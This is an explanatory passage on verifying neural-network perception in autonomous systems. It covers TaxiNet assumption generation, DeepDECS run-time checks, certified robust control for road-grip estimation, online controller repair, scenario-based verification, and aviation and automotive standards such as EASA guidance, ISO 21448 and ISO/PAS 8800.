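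Five positions and three headings give 15 possible estimates, only one of which is correct at any moment. Many of the others do no immediate harm.

| True state | Estimates that avoid failure in the next step |
|---|---|
| On the centre line, pointing straight | 15 of 15 |
| Left of the line, pointing left | 10 of 15 |
| At the left edge, pointing left | 5 of 15 |

Requiring that the estimate never change would therefore be stricter than necessary on the centre line but not enough at the edge, where a stable estimate could still be one of the ten that cause a failure.

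Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, turn this observation into a method. They first check that the aircraft is safe if perception is perfect, which exposes faults in the controller. A program then works backwards from the failure states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences define the weakest requirement on the network that guarantees safety in this system, so any network that breaks it can cause a failure.

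Checking a real network against the requirement is infeasible because it would need a model of the camera and of every scene it might capture. The researchers propose using the requirement for training and testing, or as a monitor that checks the network's outputs during operation. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it has to forbid every sequence of estimates that might be unsafe, including some harmless ones. They add that nobody knows how to derive strong guarantees for a whole vehicle from the partial guarantees of network verification.

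Errors that are harmless in one frame can add up over a long journey. If each step carried a 1% risk of failure, the risk over 30 steps would be 26%. In the simulator trials described earlier, 9.1% of runs left the runway, which shows that a controller cannot always compensate for a poor network's errors.

### DeepDECS: a certificate as a run-time guard

An earlier project by some of the same researchers did use a robustness certificate to check a network's predictions. In *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) present DeepDECS, a method for designing a controller around a network's measured error rates. The controller receives each prediction with the results of one or more checks on it, and can act more cautiously when a check fails.

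The tests covered two checks. One requires the network's confidence to be at least 80% after a correction that brings it closer to observed accuracy. The other is a Lipschitz certificate with an L2 radius of 0.05. Neither test case used camera images. In one, a simulated robot uses five numbers describing another robot's relative position and motion to predict whether the two will collide. In the other, a network uses eye movements, heart rate, steering and similar data to judge whether a driver is ready to take over from an automated car.

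The robot's controller sets how often the robot waits, depending on the prediction and the checks. The robot must complete its journey without a collision at least 75% of the time, and the designers want it to be as safe and as fast as possible. The driver-monitoring controller balances risk against the nuisance of repeated alerts. For each combination of checks, Calinescu and colleagues found the best available trade-offs and measured their average distance from those that perfect perception would allow. Smaller values are better, and the two columns use different scales.

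| Checks | Robot | Driver monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Robustness certificate | 0.13 | 78 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.14 | 48 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

The certificate helped in both cases, because the network was more accurate on inputs that had one. It was slightly more useful than the confidence threshold for the robot and less useful for driver monitoring, but using both was best. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check can never make the best possible controller worse, since the controller can ignore its result. The proof leaves out the time the check takes and assumes that the test data represent real use.

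This method treats a certificate as statistical evidence that the prediction is probably right. The calculation uses the measured accuracy of predictions on inputs that pass, so it would be equally valid for a check that proves nothing. An attacker could make wrong predictions pass, for example with the spoofed certificates described earlier. The measured rates would then no longer apply, even if every certificate were sound.

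These tests show that a robustness certificate can improve the behaviour of a whole system, but it may not do so for a camera network. Five numbers that describe a robot's motion are far easier to certify than the 216,000 values in a taxiing image, and a check that rejected most camera frames would leave the controller with few to use.

### Certified control in driving

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) connects pixel-norm certificates to a car's steering. A network estimates the tyres' grip from camera images of the road, and the controller uses this estimate to set a safe speed and keep the car in its lane. If an attacker makes a snowy road look sunny, the car may go too fast and lose stability.

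The method allows the label to change, but only to a safe replacement, meaning one that makes the controller at least as cautious. Heavy rain and snow are safe replacements for light rain, but sunshine is not. For randomized smoothing, the radius formula then uses the most frequent unsafe label in place of the runner-up.

Suppose a network labels 60% of the noisy copies of an image (σ = 0.5) "light rain", 30% "heavy rain", 5% "snow" and 5% "sunny". An ordinary certificate compares 60% with 30% and gives a radius of 0.19. A certificate against unsafe labels compares 60% with 5% and gives a radius of 0.47. Basing the requirement on the car's behaviour more than doubles the certified radius for the same network.

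The theorem assumes that the prediction on the unaltered image is right. If the network labels a snowy road "sunny", every other label counts as a safe replacement because it makes the car slower. The certificate would then hold at any radius even though the car was driving too fast.

The experiments used images from CARLA and two collections of real road photographs, and a model of the car's steering to calculate its behaviour. The table shows the instability score when an attacker tries to make the car go too fast. A score of 0 means the car is stable. For the smoothed network, the table uses the best of three noise levels.

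| Images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Instability, ordinary network | Instability, smoothed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 98.6% | 0% | 200 | 6.36 |
| RTK | 94.2% | 80% | 37.5 | 18.99 |
| RobotCar | 95.6% | 69% | 61.5 | 6.82 |

Smoothing reduced the instability, but the attacks still caused some unsafe predictions. The stability guarantee applies only when the change to the image is within the certified radius.

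A second version estimates grip as a number and uses median smoothing to put an interval around it. The controller must handle every value in the interval. Attacks raised the ordinary network's instability score from 0 to 200 on all three collections, and smoothing brought it back to 0. The car's speed hardly changed. On CARLA images, it was 16.78 with smoothing under attack and 16.82 with the ordinary network and no attack. The guarantee requires a known limit on the network's error for unaltered images. A larger allowed attack widens the interval, and in the extreme case the only safe response is to stop.

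Yang and colleagues argue that a certificate that ignores the controller is inherently limited, because some changed predictions have little effect on safety while some small errors are dangerous. Their safe replacements support the first point for grip, where it is clear which errors are cautious. There is no such simple rule for an aircraft's position, because an estimate too far to the left is harmless in one place and takes the aircraft off the taxiway in another.

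### When conditions change

The taxiing study and DeepDECS both rely on error rates that may change. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, measured the effect of such a change on a DeepDECS-style robot. At first, the network missed 10 of 210 collision courses, and the robot had a calculated 93.51% chance of completing one step of its planned path without a collision. After conditions changed, the network missed 1,200 of 1,300. With the new error rates and the same controller, the calculated chance fell to 78.78%.

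Accuracy was a poor guide to safety in their longer simulations. When the other robot's motion varied across its full range, the unrepaired network was right 68.6% of the time, and the robot avoided a collision in 78.6% of cases. Random guessing was right only 50.1% of the time, but the robot avoided a collision in 81.2% of cases, probably because guessing detects half of all collision courses while the unrepaired network missed most of them. Guessing also made the robot wait more often, so each step took longer on average.

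Fan and Lin's remedy is to monitor the network, retrain it when its accuracy drops, and calculate a new controller from the new error rates. This raised the share without a collision to 90.5%. The remedy requires the correct answer soon after each prediction, to detect a drop in accuracy. It soon becomes clear whether a robot was on a collision course, but an aircraft that relies on its camera may have no other measurement of its position.

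*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) instead measures separate error rates for conditions engineers can name in advance. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones, so a model of its errors based on a mixture of the two would be inaccurate for both.

Mixing lighting conditions can also hide risk. Suppose half of all journeys take place in bright light and half in the dark. The average accuracy is 72.56%, and if errors were independent at that rate, the chance of three wrong headings in a row would be 2.1%. The same calculation for each condition gives 0.07% in bright light and 9.8% in the dark, an average of 4.9%. This is more than twice as high because a journey in the dark has the higher error rate throughout.

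Each scenario in this method is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps. For every possible starting state, the program calculates the chance of failure during the scenario and the chances of each state at its end. It can then join scenarios together. Suppose that an aircraft starts near the centre line in bright light, and that it has a 1% chance of failing, a 95% chance of ending near the line and a 4% chance of ending far from it. It then enters a dark stretch, where the risk of failure is 5% from near the line and 30% from far away. The total risk is

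1% + 0.95 × 5% + 0.04 × 30% = 6.95%.

Watson and colleagues also give rules that limit the risk when the order and number of scenarios are unknown. Besides the taxiing aircraft, they applied the method to a simulated model racing car that uses lidar, with separate scenarios for straight sections, left turns and right turns.

An expert has to list the conditions and supply representative data for each. Bright and dark conditions are easy to name, but the expert might leave out a runway crossing that hides the centre line. Within each scenario, the model again draws errors independently, so a shadow that covers only part of the taxiway could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

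A robustness certificate could contribute to such a model as it does in DeepDECS, with a separate pass rate and accuracy for each scenario. Engineers would then see whether the network is still more accurate on certified frames than on uncertified ones in the dark.

### What aviation and automotive standards ask for

Standards for machine learning in vehicles include stability as one property among several. In its first usable guidance for machine learning applications, published in 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable, meaning that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Robustness in adverse conditions is a separate objective. A pixel-norm certificate is direct evidence of stability, but it provides little evidence of how a camera network performs in fog or low sun. Păsăreanu and colleagues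 suggest that the failure probabilities from their analysis could help fill a gap in the quantitative evaluation of AI for future certification.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, have worked on a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It is a process standard that covers how developers specify, train and verify a system. A certificate could be one of the results they record during verification.

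ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is the standard that comes closest to covering certificates. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including proofs that an output stays stable over a set of inputs. It applies to networks in any industry, so it does not specify what radius would be enough for a car or an aircraft.

The automotive standard ISO 21448, from 2022, starts from hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot detect a pedestrian against the sun. Engineers must identify the conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, test the vehicle in them, and look for conditions they have not yet thought of. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and connects the safety requirements for an AI component to those for the vehicle.

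To use a certificate in a safety case of this kind, a carmaker would have to name a hazard that small pixel changes could cause and explain where those changes would come from. It would also have to show that these changes stay within the certified radius and that the car remains safe when a frame has no certificate.
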